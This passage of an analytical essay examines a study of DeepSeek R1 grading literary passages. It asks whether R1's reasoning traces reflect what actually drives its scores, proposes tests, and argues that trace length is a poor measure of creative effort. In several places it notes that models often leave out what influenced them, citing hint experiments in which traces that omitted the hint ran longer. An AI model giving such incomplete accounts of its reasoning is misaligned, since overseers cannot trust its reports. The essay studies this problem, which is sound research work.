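R1's traces often included praise for "precise vocabulary", but simplifying the words hardly lowered its scores. Moëll takes this as a gap between the reasons in the traces and the features that affect the scores. That may be right, but the simplified version changed less of the text than the neutral version did. For the passage from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the simplified version replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger", while the neutral version rewrote the whole passage. Plain words can also be precise,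 so although the experiment shows that R1's scores depend little on sophisticated words, it doesn't quite show that the praise was false.

The effect of voice varied between passages, although the average scores had made it seem the least important quality. Rewriting Virginia Woolf's passage in a neutral voice lowered its score by 5.7 points, while the same change lowered George Orwell's by only 0.4.

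The traces are more useful as evidence of which texts R1 recognised. R1 named the author or the work in 6 of the 30 traces, writing in one that "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately". This is good evidence that it recognised those six texts. The lack of a name in the other 24 is much weaker evidence that it didn't recognise them, because models often fail to mention what influenced them. R1 may well have recognised James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, for example, without naming it.

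Recognising a famous author might also have raised R1's scores. The four novels it named averaged 9.5, while Baldwin's got 8, but this compares four books with one. Moëll's own imitations of five authors averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals, but Moëll acknowledges that the imitations are also worse writing. A better test would show R1 the same passage under different authors' names.

| Conclusion about R1 | What could establish it | Moëll's evidence |
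|---|---|---|
| It recognised some famous texts | Reading the traces | It named 6 of 30 |
| It praises precision and control | Reading the traces | The words it used about the best texts |
| Its scores depend more on sentence structure than on word choice | Changing the passages | Losses of 2.78 and 0.41 points, from changes of unequal size |
| It scores a text higher when it recognises the author | Changing only the author's name | Imitations, which also differ in quality |
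| Its written reasons determine its scores | Changing the traces | None |

Wang's three conditions concern the last conclusion. Moëll changed the passages but not the traces, so the study tests none of those conditions. To test the first, a researcher could replace the praise in a trace with a complaint and see whether the score falls. To test the second, the researcher could replace the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. To test the third, the researcher could have R1 give a score before writing any reasons. If R1 still gave *Beloved* a 9, the reasons would probably justify a judgment it had already made.

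For four of the five novels, R1's score did not change across the five runs. This could happen if the score was already determined before R1 started writing, but also if R1 wrote similar reasons each time and they led to the same score.

### Why trace length is a poor measure of creative effort

R1's traces were 25% longer for the texts it put at the wrong level. Moëll interprets this to mean that the model detected that these cases were difficult and analyzed them more without resolving them. With only six such texts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

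Other researchers also treat long traces as a sign of effort. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) compare this with how psychologists use response times, where a slower answer may indicate more mental work. They warn that traces may differ in length because of a habit of style or the way the model follows instructions, rather than the process a researcher wants to measure.

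The number of tokens measures how much computation a model did, but it doesn't show what the computation was for. Suppose one model adopts the first plot it thinks of and writes a complete 500-word draft in its trace, while another considers ten one-line plots, rejects nine and starts its answer. The first trace is several times as long, but the second contains more of what most people would call creative effort.

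Some of the work may not appear in the trace, as when a model chooses a rhyme before starting a line. Training can also make a trace much shorter while keeping most of its benefit, as it did for Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata's planner.

A longer trace is also not necessarily a more complete account. In Anthropic's 2025 hint experiments, traces in which models didn't mention the hint were substantially longer on average than those in which they acknowledged it.

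With commercial models, readers can't judge the length of a trace from its summary. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, but that number depends partly on the effort level the developer selected. It can also mislead when a user asks for several drafts, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can by default reread their reasoning from earlier turns. A short trace for the second draft may therefore build on a long plan the model wrote for the first.
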